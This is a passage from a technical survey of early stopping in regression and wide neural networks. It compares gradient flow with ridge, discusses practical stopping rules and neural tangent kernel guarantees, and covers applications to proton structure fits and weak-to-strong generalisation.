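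*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) covers targets of any shape. It assumes that the features are independent after rescaling, with light tails, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded. For every such problem and every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives a prediction error within a constant factor of ridge's. This largely settles the question that Ali and colleagues left open, although the constant can exceed 1.69. Ridge has no such guarantee relative to early stopping, because even with the best penalty its error can fall at a slower rate than early stopping's as $n$ grows.

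Ridge has higher risk than early stopping on sufficiently smooth targets because it always leaves about $\kappa/\lambda$ of a strong coefficient unfitted. This contributes a squared bias of order $\kappa^2$, however smooth the target. With eigenvalues $j^{-\gamma}$ the variance is of order $\kappa^{-1/\gamma}/n$, and balancing the two gives a risk of $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$. This is the classical rate for smoothness $s = 2$, and further smoothness does not improve it for ridge, a limit statisticians call saturation. Gradient flow avoids saturation because its unfitted fraction falls exponentially with training time. For $\gamma = 2$ and $s = 4$, early stopping reaches $n^{-8/9}$ and ridge only $n^{-4/5}$. Ignoring constants, ridge's risk is then 2.3 times as large at 10,000 examples.

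The small example from the previous section, with one strong signal mode and 100 weak noise modes, shows the same effect. The best stopping time gives a risk of 0.096. The best ridge penalty, about 0.23, gives 0.118, because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise modes also removes almost a fifth of the signal.

The results of Stark and Steinberger and of Wu and colleagues are compatible. When ridge does better in the random-weight setting, its advantage is at most about 21%, which is too small to show up in a comparison up to constant factors. When early stopping does better, its advantage can grow without limit with more data. Classification error can behave differently, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a family of kernels for which tuned ridge beats every stopping time.

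Early stopping is not always the best way to use the data, either. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with one useful direction and at least $n^2$ very weak ones. Together, the weak directions absorb part of the signal and act like a ridge penalty of about $1/n$ that no stopping time can remove. The error of gradient descent is then at least of order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, while stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once reaches order $(\log n)/n$.

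### The best time is an oracle quantity

All the best times so far are oracle times, because calculating them requires the true coefficients and the noise level. The formula of Shen and colleagues contains the signal-to-noise ratio $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/\sigma^2$. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in that ratio, but not equally in both directions. Suppose all eigenvalues are one and the squared coefficients are 100 times the noise variance $\epsilon^2$, so that the best time is 4.6. Overestimating the noise variance tenfold moves the stopping time to 2.4 and raises the risk by two thirds, while underestimating it tenfold moves the time to 6.9 and raises the risk by less than 1%. With unequal eigenvalues, underestimating the noise can raise the risk far more, because the extra training time adds noise from slow modes.

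### A held-out set

Practitioners usually choose the stopping time by setting some examples aside, training on the rest, measuring the error on the held-out examples at regular intervals and keeping the weights with the lowest error. This requires no knowledge of the noise level or the target. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives an optimal stopping time but uses held-out data in its experiments, and acknowledges that one can compute the optimal time only under ideal theoretical conditions.

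The held-out examples must come from the same distribution as future data and be independent of the training set. If they include near-copies of training examples, fitting the training noise lowers the held-out error, and training runs too long. Noise in the held-out labels is less of a problem in regression. It adds the same $\sigma^2$ to the expected error at every $t$, so it makes the measured curve noisier but doesn't move the minimum of the expected error.

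Holding out data also shrinks the training set. Litman and Guo (2026) state in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that the held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the risk of a model trained on the smaller, remaining set. The best stopping time is earlier for a smaller set. With $\gamma = 2$ and $s = 1$, it grows as $n^{2/3}$, so holding out 20% of the data shortens it by about 14%. Someone who then retrains on all the data for the same time stops slightly too soon.

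A rule that stops at the first rise in held-out error can also fail badly. In the reversed example from the previous section, the risk begins to rise at $t \approx 0.001$ and has a second minimum at $t \approx 240$.

### A rule based on the kernel and the noise level

Raskutti and colleagues avoid holding out data by estimating the balance between bias and variance. They compute the eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$ of the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)/n$. In terms of training time, gradient descent stops just before

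$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min\bigl(\hat\lambda_i t,\,1\bigr) \;>\; \frac{1}{4e^2\,t}, \qquad e \approx 2.718 .$$

The left side is roughly $\sigma^2/n$ times the number of modes that training has reached, which approximates the variance. The right side falls with $t$ in the same way as a bound on the squared bias of a target with smoothness $s = 1$. At the stopping time, the error at the training inputs is of the optimal order with high probability. In simulations with a kernel for functions with one derivative, the rule compared favourably with using a held-out set to choose the stopping time, especially for larger samples.

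The user must know $\sigma$ and have a fixed kernel that suits the target. With eigenvalues $j^{-2}$, assuming twice the true $\sigma$ gives 40% of the correct training time, and assuming half the true $\sigma$ gives 2.5 times the correct time.

Apart from the value of $\sigma$, the rule does not use the labels, so it cannot adjust to a target smoother than $s = 1$. In the earlier example with 10,000 examples, the best time was about 464 for $s = 1$ and 40 for $s = 2$. Stopping at 464 when $s = 2$ raises the risk from about 0.0013 to 0.0022, ignoring constants. This limitation applies when the eigenvalues are fixed. If training also adjusts them, one stopping time can work well without knowledge of the target.

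### The discrepancy principle

The discrepancy principle does use the labels. The true function would leave a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2$ on the training set, so the rule stops training when the training error has fallen to that level. In the sequence model with $n$ modes, the expected training error is

$$\sum_{j \le n} e^{-2\lambda_j t}\theta_j^2 \;+\; \sigma^2 \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{j \le n}\bigl(1 - e^{-2\lambda_j t}\bigr).$$

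It equals $\sigma^2$ when the squared bias (the first sum) equals the last term. For power-law eigenvalues, the last term is of the same order as the variance, so the rule balances squared bias and variance without requiring knowledge of the target's smoothness.

The drawback is extreme sensitivity to the assumed noise variance. In one case with 10,000 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, training has fitted 22 modes at the best stopping time. If the user assumes a noise variance of 0.9, training continues until it has fitted about 1,000 modes, and the variance rises from about 0.002 to 0.1. If the user assumes 1.1, training stops while the squared bias is still about 0.1. The same 10% error would change Raskutti and colleagues' stopping time by only about 7%.

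Even knowing $\sigma^2$ exactly is not enough, because the average squared noise varies from one training set to another. For Gaussian noise, this average has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.014 here, which is several times the risk at the best stopping time. In *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (2020), Celisse and Wahl therefore also study an improved rule that smooths the residuals before comparing them with the noise level.

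For linear models, Stark and Steinberger show how to estimate the noise level even when there are more features than examples. If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the average squared label estimates $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. Writing $X$ for the matrix of inputs and $y$ for the vector of labels, the quantity

$$\frac{\lVert X^{\top}y\rVert^2}{n^2} - \frac{d}{n}\,\frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{n}$$

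estimates $\tau^2$ alone, and subtracting it from the average squared label leaves $\sigma^2$. Their general version handles correlated features and costs about as much as a single ridge fit, but it too assumes that the signal does not line up with the extreme eigenvectors.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation rotates the held-out set through the data, so that every example is used for both training and testing. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains $n$ models, each on all but one example, and averages their errors on the omitted examples. It does not require a value of $\sigma$. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that in linear regression with $n$ and $d$ growing in proportion, the leave-one-out error converges to the true risk at all stopping times up to a fixed limit. Stopping where this error is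 smallest is therefore asymptotically as good as stopping at the oracle time within that range. The result does not require a linear target. Five- or ten-fold cross-validation can have substantial bias in the same setting, because each model trains on noticeably fewer examples.

The drawback is that the direct method takes on the order of $10^{16}$ operations for 10,000 examples, 10,000 features and 10,000 steps. Patil and colleagues derive an exact shortcut that reduces this to about $10^{12}$, but it requires a full spectral decomposition of the data.

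A much cheaper approximation, generalised cross-validation, trains one model and corrects its training error for the noise it has fitted. For gradient flow the estimate is

$$\text{training error} \;\Big/\; \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\hat\lambda_i t}\Bigr)^{2},$$

where the $\hat\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}/n$, and the denominator is the square of the average unfitted fraction. The corresponding formula for ridge converges to the true risk. Patil and colleagues prove that for gradient descent it fails at almost every stopping time, even with a linear target, independent Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. The failure is worst when there are more features than examples. As training continues, the estimate then grows without bound while the true risk stays finite, so it can rule out a late stop that would in fact be best.

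The formula for $\kappa$ helps explain why the two methods differ. Ridge applies the same penalty whichever examples are in the training set. Adding the missing example back with the leave-one-out model's prediction as its label does not change the ridge solution, which gives a simple correction. The penalty implied by a stopping time depends on the eigenvalues of the data, so removing an example changes it. Patil and colleagues recover the correct leave-one-out path by updating the substitute label at every step.

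### From training time to steps

When the step size changes during training, $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, so 1,000 steps of size 0.01 followed by 1,000 of size 0.001 give $t = 11$. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, with 100 examples and steps of size 0.25, the error reached its minimum within about 20 steps, or by about $t = 5$.

For gradient descent to be comparable with gradient flow, its step size $\eta$ should stay below $1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Fitting half of a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ therefore takes at least about $0.69\,\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_j$ steps, or 6,900 if $\lambda_j$ is 10,000 times smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$. For a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the ridge penalty equivalent to $k$ steps is $\lambda/((1-\eta\lambda)^{-k}-1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, 100 steps of size 0.1 are equivalent to a penalty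 of 0.000027, and gradient flow at $t = 10$ is equivalent to 0.000045. Both penalties are negligible.

The conversion also depends on how the software defines the loss. Many libraries omit the factor ½ from the mean squared error. This doubles the gradient, so 1,000 steps of size 0.01 correspond to $t = 20$ instead of 10.

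## When a wide network behaves like a fixed-feature model

A network that trains its first layer can still behave like a fixed-feature model if it is wide enough and starts from large enough weights. Each mode of its prediction then follows the exponential filter, with a kernel determined by the initial weights.

### Linearising the network

Take a two-layer ReLU network with the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ in front of the sum, keep every second-layer weight $a_i$ fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and train only the first-layer weights $w_i$. This is the large-weight start described earlier, because $a_i/\sqrt{m}$ equals $\sqrt{m}\,a_i/m$. While the weights stay close to their initial values $w_i(0)$, the output is approximately

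$$f(x;W) \approx f(x;W_0) + \sum_{i=1}^m g_i(x)\cdot\bigl(w_i - w_i(0)\bigr), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{m}}\,\sigma'(w_i(0)\cdot x)\,x .$$

The right side is linear in the weights but not in $x$. The gradients $g_i(x)$ supply its $md$ fixed features. The derivative $\sigma'$ is one where a neuron is active and zero elsewhere, so each neuron contributes a copy of the input if its initial weights make it active on that input, and zero otherwise.

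Theorists often start the neurons in pairs with equal $w_i$ and opposite $a_i$, which makes the initial output exactly zero. Gradient flow on the linearised model then changes the prediction at any input according to

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \kappa(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f_t(x_i)\bigr), \qquad \kappa(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^m g_i(x)\cdot g_i(x').$$

The function $\kappa$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. For a wide network with random initial weights, the sum is close to its average and no longer depends on the particular draw. If two inputs of length one meet at an angle $\theta$, a random neuron is active on both with probability $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, which gives

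$$\kappa(x,x') = \cos\theta\,\Bigl(\frac12 - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\Bigr).$$

The kernel is ½ for identical inputs and zero for perpendicular ones. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) derives the kernel's eigenvalues for inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere. The $d$ linear functions of the input share the largest eigenvalue, $1/(4d)$. The quadratic modes have eigenvalues of about $1/(\pi d^2)$, so with 100 input dimensions they take about 80 times as long to fit as the linear ones.

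The eigenvalue is exactly zero for odd polynomials of degree three and above. This limitation comes from the architecture and would remain even if the weights moved. Since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$ for ReLU, $f(x)-f(-x)$ is always linear in $x$ when the neurons have no bias terms, so no amount of training can fit a cubic component.

### Why each weight barely moves

The linear approximation is only useful if the weights stay near their starting values while the output changes a lot. Both can happen because the many neurons share the work. The gradient of the loss gives

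$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \bigl(y_j - f_t(x_j)\bigr)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j .$$

If the inputs have length one and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, the training error starts at one or less and never rises, so the average on the right has length at most one. Each neuron therefore moves by at most $t/\sqrt{m}$ in time $t$, which changes its contribution to the output by at most $t/m$. The contributions of all $m$ neurons can change in the same direction, so the total change can be of order $t$ at any width.

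With a million neurons, $t=100$ and $d=100$, no weight vector moves by more than 0.1, while its initial length is about 10 under standard Gaussian initialisation. A ReLU neuron changes its feature at an input only if it switches on or off there, which requires $|w_i(0)\cdot x|$ to be at most 0.1. Since $w_i(0)\cdot x$ has a standard normal distribution, on average at most 8% of the neurons can switch at any given input, so the kernel stays roughly constant.

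This simple bound grows with $t$, so the width must grow as $t^2$ to keep the same accuracy. If the training error falls exponentially, the total movement stays finite however long training lasts, and a single width is enough for all training times.

### Width and scale

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, proved a version of this for networks that train both layers. Let $\lambda_n$ be the smallest eigenvalue among the matrices of kernel values at the training inputs, with each matrix divided by $n$. If the width is at least of order $n^2/\lambda_n^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed failure probability, gradient flow fits any labels at an exponential rate. The distance each weight moves tends to zero as the width grows. Throughout training, the network stays close to a kernel method with a kernel determined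 by the initial weights.

Since $\lambda_n$ can't exceed $1/n$, the condition requires a width of at least order $n^6$. Ignoring constants, that is $10^{18}$ neurons for 1,000 examples. The condition is sufficient, but the proof doesn't show that narrower networks behave differently.

The result holds even when the second-layer weights start very small. Small initial weights allowed feature learning in the earlier discussion, but here the output layer fits the data before the features have had time to change. The network has no factor in front of the sum, so each second-layer weight needs to change by only about $1/m$ to fit the labels. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the second-layer weight it feeds, so if the second layer starts at size $1/m$, the first layer moves by only about $1/m^2$.

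### A guarantee for a stopped network

A stopped network needs an error bound at a finite time. Park and colleagues obtain one by comparing two runs from the same initial weights. One run follows gradient flow on the $n$ noisy examples and produces $\hat f_t$. The other, which exists only in the proof, follows gradient flow on the full data distribution and produces $f_t$. Then

$$\lVert \hat f_t - f_* \rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\lVert \hat f_t - f_t\rVert}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\lVert f_t - f_*\rVert}_{\text{approximation error}},$$

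where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the root mean square over new inputs. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto had compared the same two paths for kernel methods in 2007. The approximation error plays the part of the bias, and the estimation error contains the effects of both label noise and the choice of training inputs.

The stopping time depends on the desired accuracy $\epsilon$. (In this argument $\epsilon$ is an error tolerance, not the noise level of the sequence model.) List the modes from the largest eigenvalue down, and keep just enough of them that the part of the target outside the list has norm at most $\epsilon/4$. The eigenvalue of the last mode kept is $\lambda_\epsilon$. Training stops at

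$$T = \frac{2}{\lambda_\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{2}{\epsilon}.$$

The proof bounds the approximation error by showing that the weights of a sufficiently wide network move by less than $4/(\lambda_\epsilon\sqrt{m})$, so the kernel stays almost constant and the error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_\epsilon t/2}$. At $t=T$ this factor equals $\epsilon/2$. The argument requires the error left in the chosen modes to be at least as large as the error outside them, and the proof shows that this holds until $T$.

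The estimation error starts at zero because both runs start from the same weights. One run's initial gradient is an average over $n$ examples and the other's is the corresponding expectation, so the law of large numbers makes them close. The proof then repeats the comparison for the gradients' rate of change, then for the rate of change of that rate, and so on. After $U$ rounds the remaining term is of order $(8T/d)^U/U!$, which is small for large $U$ because of the factorial. This avoids a bound that covers all possible weights at once, which would be useless for a network this large. With enough examples, the estimation error at $T$ is at most $\epsilon/2$, so the total error is at most $\epsilon$.

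If the target is almost entirely linear, $\lambda_\epsilon = 1/(4d)$ and $T = 8d\ln(2/\epsilon)$, which is about 2,400 for $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. If the target also needs the quadratic modes, $T$ rises to about 190,000. The loss in the proof has no factor ½, so these times double in the convention used so far. $T$ is sufficient but not optimal. Under the proof's loss, the linearised model fits a mode at rate $2\lambda$, four times the rate that the proof guarantees, so it would reach the same accuracy at about $T/4$. Calculating $T$ requires knowing which modes the target uses.

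The result assumes that inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. Training updates only the first layer, starting from paired Gaussian weights. Park and colleagues describe the result as covering arbitrary bounded targets, but their network has no bias terms, so the result can't cover a target whose odd part is nonlinear.

The size requirements are far more restrictive. For a linear target, the conditions require a width above about $2.7\times10^7\,d^5$, or more than $10^{22}$ neurons for 1,000 input dimensions. At $\epsilon=0.1$, they also require more than $10^{40}$ examples. In the sequence model, $d$ noisy coefficients add a variance of roughly $\sigma^2 d/n$, which suggests that far fewer examples are enough. With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $d=1{,}000$, this variance falls to 0.01 at 25,000 examples. The theorem establishes that a good stopping time exists for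 some very large network, but its constants don't indicate how large the network or dataset must be in practice.

### When the noise enters

A separate theorem on overfitting in the same paper bounds the training error by $e^{-t/(4d)}$, which would make it at most $\epsilon^2/4$ at the stopping time $T$. The network would then have both fitted the noise and learned the target, a case of benign overfitting.

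The proof of this theorem wrongly takes the smallest eigenvalue of the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values to be at least $n/(5d)$. Every diagonal entry of that matrix is ½, and the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix never exceeds its smallest diagonal entry. This bound is therefore false whenever $n$ is more than $2.5d$, and the theorem's assumptions require $n$ to be many times $d$.

A later paper by the same three researchers gives a bound that contradicts the claimed speed. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove that gradient flow with any fixed kernel, started from zero, satisfies

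$$\mathbb{E}[\text{training error at } t] \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k_{\max}\,t}{n}},$$

where $k_{\max}$ is the largest value of $k(x,x)$. Two facts combine to give this. Every kernel has a norm that measures how rough a function is, and after time $t$ the norm of the fitted function is at most $\sqrt{t}$ for labels between $-1$ and $1$. Independent noise at $n$ inputs, in turn, correlates only weakly with any function of limited norm, by an amount that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. To fit a fixed fraction of the noise, training must therefore run for a time at least proportional to $n$. The bound also holds on average for a stopping time that someone chooses after looking at the data.

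For the tangent kernel above, $k_{\max}=\tfrac12$. If the target is linear, $\sigma=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and there are 1,000 times as many examples as dimensions, the expected training error at $T=8d\ln 20$ is at least 0.14, more than half the noise variance of 0.25. The overfitting theorem would imply an error below 0.003. At time $T$, a very wide network has learned the linear target but has left most of the noise unfitted.

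The estimation-error proof uses results from the same appendix as the faulty theorem, in particular that the weights stay near their initial values. When training stops early, that result does not depend on the faulty eigenvalue bound. The training error never rises, so no neuron can move further than $4T/\sqrt{md}$ by time $T$. For a linear target, this limit is only a logarithmic factor larger than the movement the paper assumes. The 2024 analysis is therefore more convincing about early stopping than about benign overfitting.

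### Other guarantees for stopped networks

Theorists had already connected early stopping with label noise in wide networks. In 2020 Mingchen Li, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Samet Oymak analysed networks with one hidden layer on clustered data with some wrong labels. They proved that gradient descent first fits the correct labels while the weights stay near their starting values, and must move the weights much further to fit the wrong ones. E and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a network stopped early can generalise without being overparameterised if the target suits the kernel.

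*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) derives finite-sample rates for a problem with two nested regressions. The inner regression learns a function whose targets depend on an adjustable parameter $\omega$, and the outer regression evaluates that function against separate labels. Improving $\omega$ by gradient steps requires estimates of two regression functions, and the paper estimates each with a two-layer ReLU network that has bias terms and is trained with early stopping.

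The proof that the network stays in the fixed-feature regime fails on a rare event. A high-probability guarantee can exclude that event, but their bounds hold on average over datasets, and an unbounded error on the event could dominate the average. They therefore truncate the network, setting its output to zero on that event, so that the error is bounded and, because the event is rare, adds little to the average.

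The errors of the two stopped networks limit how close $\omega$ comes to a stationary point. One term in the bound shrinks with more gradient steps on $\omega$, but another is proportional to the sum of the two squared regression errors, and only more data or a better stopping time can reduce it. The error that falls more slowly dominates this sum, so giving one regression far more examples than the other is wasteful.

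### A fit of the proton's structure

The theorems require enormous widths, but the same description can be useful for small networks. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, applied it to the fitting of parton distribution functions, which describe how a proton's momentum is shared among its quarks and gluons. Physicists can't measure these functions directly, so they infer them from scattering experiments, whose results depend on the functions through known integrals. A finite set of measurements doesn't determine a continuous function, so the fitting method determines whatever the data don't.

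Their network has two hidden layers, with 25 and 20 neurons, and 763 parameters for 2,968 data points, so it is neither wide nor overparameterised. They trained it by plain gradient descent for up to 20,000 steps and left out some physical constraints that the theory can't yet handle. They generated synthetic data by taking predictions from a known set of distributions (the "teacher") and adding random noise with the covariance of the real experiments.

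If the tangent kernel is constant, the trained output is linear in the data, so it splits exactly into contributions from the teacher, the noise and the initial weights. Chiefa and colleagues found that a few leading modes were enough to reconstruct the teacher, while the modes that training reached later carried the noise. The signal therefore lay in the fast modes, as early stopping requires. This is weaker evidence about the true proton, because the teacher was an earlier fit by the same family of methods.

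The formula was validated against the trained network, but it describes training only after the kernel has settled. The kernel changes early in training, so the formula tracks most of a run but can't predict the kernel it relies on. The initial weights don't bias the central result, but they do affect the final uncertainty, and where there are no data their contribution is comparable to that of the data. Very small initial weights slow training because the network then behaves like a linear one.

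The fit used an ensemble of networks, which shows how the variance defined earlier can appear in practice. Each network was trained on data with the same simulated experimental noise plus its own random disturbance. The spread of the ensemble measures the fit's sensitivity to these individual disturbances, but the shared noise shifts all the networks together without adding to the spread.

### A student that beats its teacher

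In a second application, the errors in the labels come from another model, with no label noise. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong "student" model trains only on the predictions of a weaker "teacher" and ends up more accurate than the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies this for two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. The teacher has $m$ neurons and the best possible output weights for the true target, so its errors come only from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide, starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the teacher's predictions. By time $t$, it has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_j t}$ of the teacher's coefficient in each mode $j$.

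A student that trains forever copies the teacher exactly, mistakes included. Before that, averaging over the teacher's random features gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_t - f_*\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f_t - f_*\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_t - \bar f_t\rVert^2,$$

where $f_t$ is the student's prediction and $\bar f_t$ its average over possible teachers. The identity has the same form as the one for label noise, with the teacher's random features in place of the noise. In the approximate formulas that Oliveira and Paquette derive, the squared bias falls throughout training and the variance rises from zero.

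If the variance ends up larger than the squared bias, the two curves cross at some finite time, which the paper calls optimal. The crossing is generally not the exact minimum of their sum, which occurs where the two slopes cancel. But the squared bias is larger before the crossing than at it, and the variance is larger after it, so the error at the crossing is at most twice the minimum.

Suppose the whole target lies in one mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and has mean square one. The teacher can represent roughly the $m$ modes with the largest eigenvalues. Let $\nu$ be the eigenvalue at the edge of that range. The teacher's error is then

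$$\frac{\nu}{\lambda+\nu} = \Bigl(\frac{\nu}{\lambda+\nu}\Bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda\nu}{(\lambda+\nu)^2}.$$

The squared term is bias, which the student can't remove. The last term is variance, and when it is spread across many slow modes, a student that stops training early enough copies very little of it. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the bias accounts for 0.01 and the variance for 0.09, so the student's error can fall to nearly 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette prove that, for any target with mean square one, no stopping time can bring the student's error below the square of the teacher's error.

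For ReLU features and a target that is a single spherical harmonic (a mode of fixed polynomial degree on the sphere), stopping training at a suitable time reaches this limit up to a constant. With 100 dimensions, a linear target and a teacher of 1,000 neurons, the errors are about 0.1 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. The ReLU result assumes that the features behave statistically like Gaussian ones. Simulations of gradient flow matched the formulas closely.

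The improvement can be smaller when the target mixes several degrees. Each degree needs its own stopping time, and when these are far apart the student must either leave part of the target unlearned or copy some of the teacher's errors.

### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The main objection to all this work is that it describes networks that do not learn features, when feature learning is widely thought to be what makes networks useful. Park and colleagues acknowledge this concern about their own analysis, but respond that, for general regression, the evidence outside the fixed-feature regime was still empirical or fragmentary. This explains why theorists study the regime, but does not show that useful networks belong to it.

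In the fixed-feature regime, the features stay as they were at the start, and how much of each is fitted by a given training time depends only on its eigenvalue. The tangent kernel on the sphere treats all directions alike, so modes of the same degree share one eigenvalue. Suppose the target is a quadratic function of a single direction $v$ in 100 dimensions. It occupies one quadratic mode, but training fits all 5,049 quadratic modes at the same speed. By the time it has fitted half of the signal, it has also fitted half of the noise in the other 5,048.

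No stopping time can separate the relevant mode from the irrelevant ones. If the target has mean square one and $\sigma^2=0.25$, then with 100,000 examples the sequence model gives a risk of about 0.012 at the best stopping time. Almost all of this risk comes from the irrelevant modes, while noise in the relevant mode contributes only 0.0000025. A model that learned $v$ from the data would need to estimate about 100 numbers instead of 5,049.

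The analysis by E and colleagues suggests that the number of examples needed to learn a target can grow exponentially with the dimension if the target does not suit the kernel.

El Khoury and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data outside the fixed-feature regime, which is the regime the rates cover. With some initial weights, the inner network learned features and the whole method performed better than it did in that regime. The experiments concern one nested problem, so they don't measure how much feature learning helps in ordinary regression.

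## When both layers learn: strong coefficients grow first

A fixed-feature model fits all modes with the same eigenvalue at the same speed, whether they contain signal or noise. Adding one trainable weight per mode makes this speed depend on the current size of the mode's coefficient.

### Two weights multiplied together

In the sequence model with fixed features, the estimate of $\theta_j$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\beta_j$, and training changes only $\beta_j$. Li and Lin replace the fixed factor with a second trainable weight:

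$$\hat\theta_j = a_j\,\beta_j, \qquad a_j(0) = \sqrt{\lambda_j}, \qquad \beta_j(0) = 0 .$$

The weight $a_j$ corresponds to the first layer of a network and sets the strength of the feature, while $\beta_j$ is the output weight. The learned eigenvalue at time $t$ is $a_j(t)^2$. For a single mode, dropping the index, gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac12(z-\hat\theta)^2$ gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \beta\,(z-\hat\theta), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = a\,(z-\hat\theta).$$

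Multiply the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2\beta$. The right sides are then identical, so $a^2$ and $\beta^2$ change at the same rate and their difference keeps its initial value:

$$a^2 - \beta^2 = \lambda .$$

By the product rule, $\hat\theta$ changes at the rate $(a^2+\beta^2)(z-\hat\theta)$. Since $(a^2+\beta^2)^2 = (a^2-\beta^2)^2 + 4a^2\beta^2$, the conserved quantity turns this into an equation for $\hat\theta$ alone:

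$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4\hat\theta^2}\;(z - \hat\theta).$$

With fixed features, the factor in front is $\lambda$ throughout. Here it starts at $\lambda$ and increases as the coefficient grows. Once $\hat\theta$ is well above $\lambda/2$, the factor is about $2\hat\theta$, so growth is roughly exponential until the coefficient approaches $z$. The exponential rate is about $2z$, which means that a large observation takes off early and a small one stays near zero for a long time. (Negative observations behave in the same way with the signs reversed.)

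For $z$ well above $\lambda$, the model has fitted half of the observation at about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{2z}\,\ln\frac{4z}{\lambda},$$

compared with $0.69/\lambda$ for fixed features. The eigenvalue now enters only through a logarithm. For $z=1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the two times are 3 and 69. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-8}$ instead, they are about 10 and 69 million.

### A signal and a noise observation

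Li and Lin also use a simpler equation with an explicit solution. It replaces the square root with $\lambda + 2\hat\theta$, and for positive $z$ it gives

$$\tilde\theta(t) = \frac{\lambda\,(E-1)}{2z + \lambda E}\;z, \qquad E = e^{(2z+\lambda)t}.$$

The square root always lies between $(\lambda+2\hat\theta)/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda+2\hat\theta$, so the true estimate always lies between $\tilde\theta(t/\sqrt2)$ and $\tilde\theta(t)$.

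Suppose two modes have the same eigenvalue, 0.01, but one has a signal observation of 1 and the other a noise observation of 0.1. According to the simpler equation, the network has fitted 99% of the signal and 8% of the noise at $t=5$. The exact equation gives 98% and 6%. A fixed-feature model has fitted only 5% of each by then, and when it reaches 99% of the signal, at $t\approx 460$, it has also fitted 99% of the noise.

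| Training time | Signal, both weights trained | Noise, both weights trained | Either one, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 98% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 59% | 18% |
| 40 | 100% | 99% | 33% |

Early stopping is still necessary, because by $t=40$ the model has fitted almost all of the noise. But there is now a period when it has learned the signal but little of the noise. Suppose 100 modes contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, one further mode has a true coefficient of 1 and the same noise, and all 101 eigenvalues are 0.01. With fixed features, the lowest risk at any stopping time is 0.50. With both weights trained, the risk at $t=5$ is about 0.02.

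This happens because the signal mode's learned eigenvalue grows from 0.01 to 0.99 by $t=5$, while the noise mode's grows from 0.01 to only 0.013. However, training depends on the observed coefficient, not the true one, so an unusually large noise value makes its mode's eigenvalue grow just as a signal of the same size would.

### One stopping time for every target

With fixed features, the best stopping time depends on where the signal lies in the eigenvalue order, but when both weights are trained, stopping at a time of order $1/\epsilon$ works for a wide range of targets. Here $\epsilon = \sigma/\sqrt n$ is again the noise level of a coefficient.

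The half-fitting time explains this choice. A typical noise observation has size $\epsilon$, so at $t = c/\epsilon$ the exponent $2zt$ is about $2c$. If the initial eigenvalue $\lambda$ is small, the estimate is still a constant multiple of $\lambda$. For a signal in mode $j$, suppose that $\lambda_j \approx j^{-\gamma}$ and that $j$ is no larger than some fixed power of $1/\epsilon$. Then $\ln(4z/\lambda_j)$ is at most a multiple of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so every such coefficient above a suitable multiple of $\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon)$ is at least half fitted by then, wherever it is in the order.

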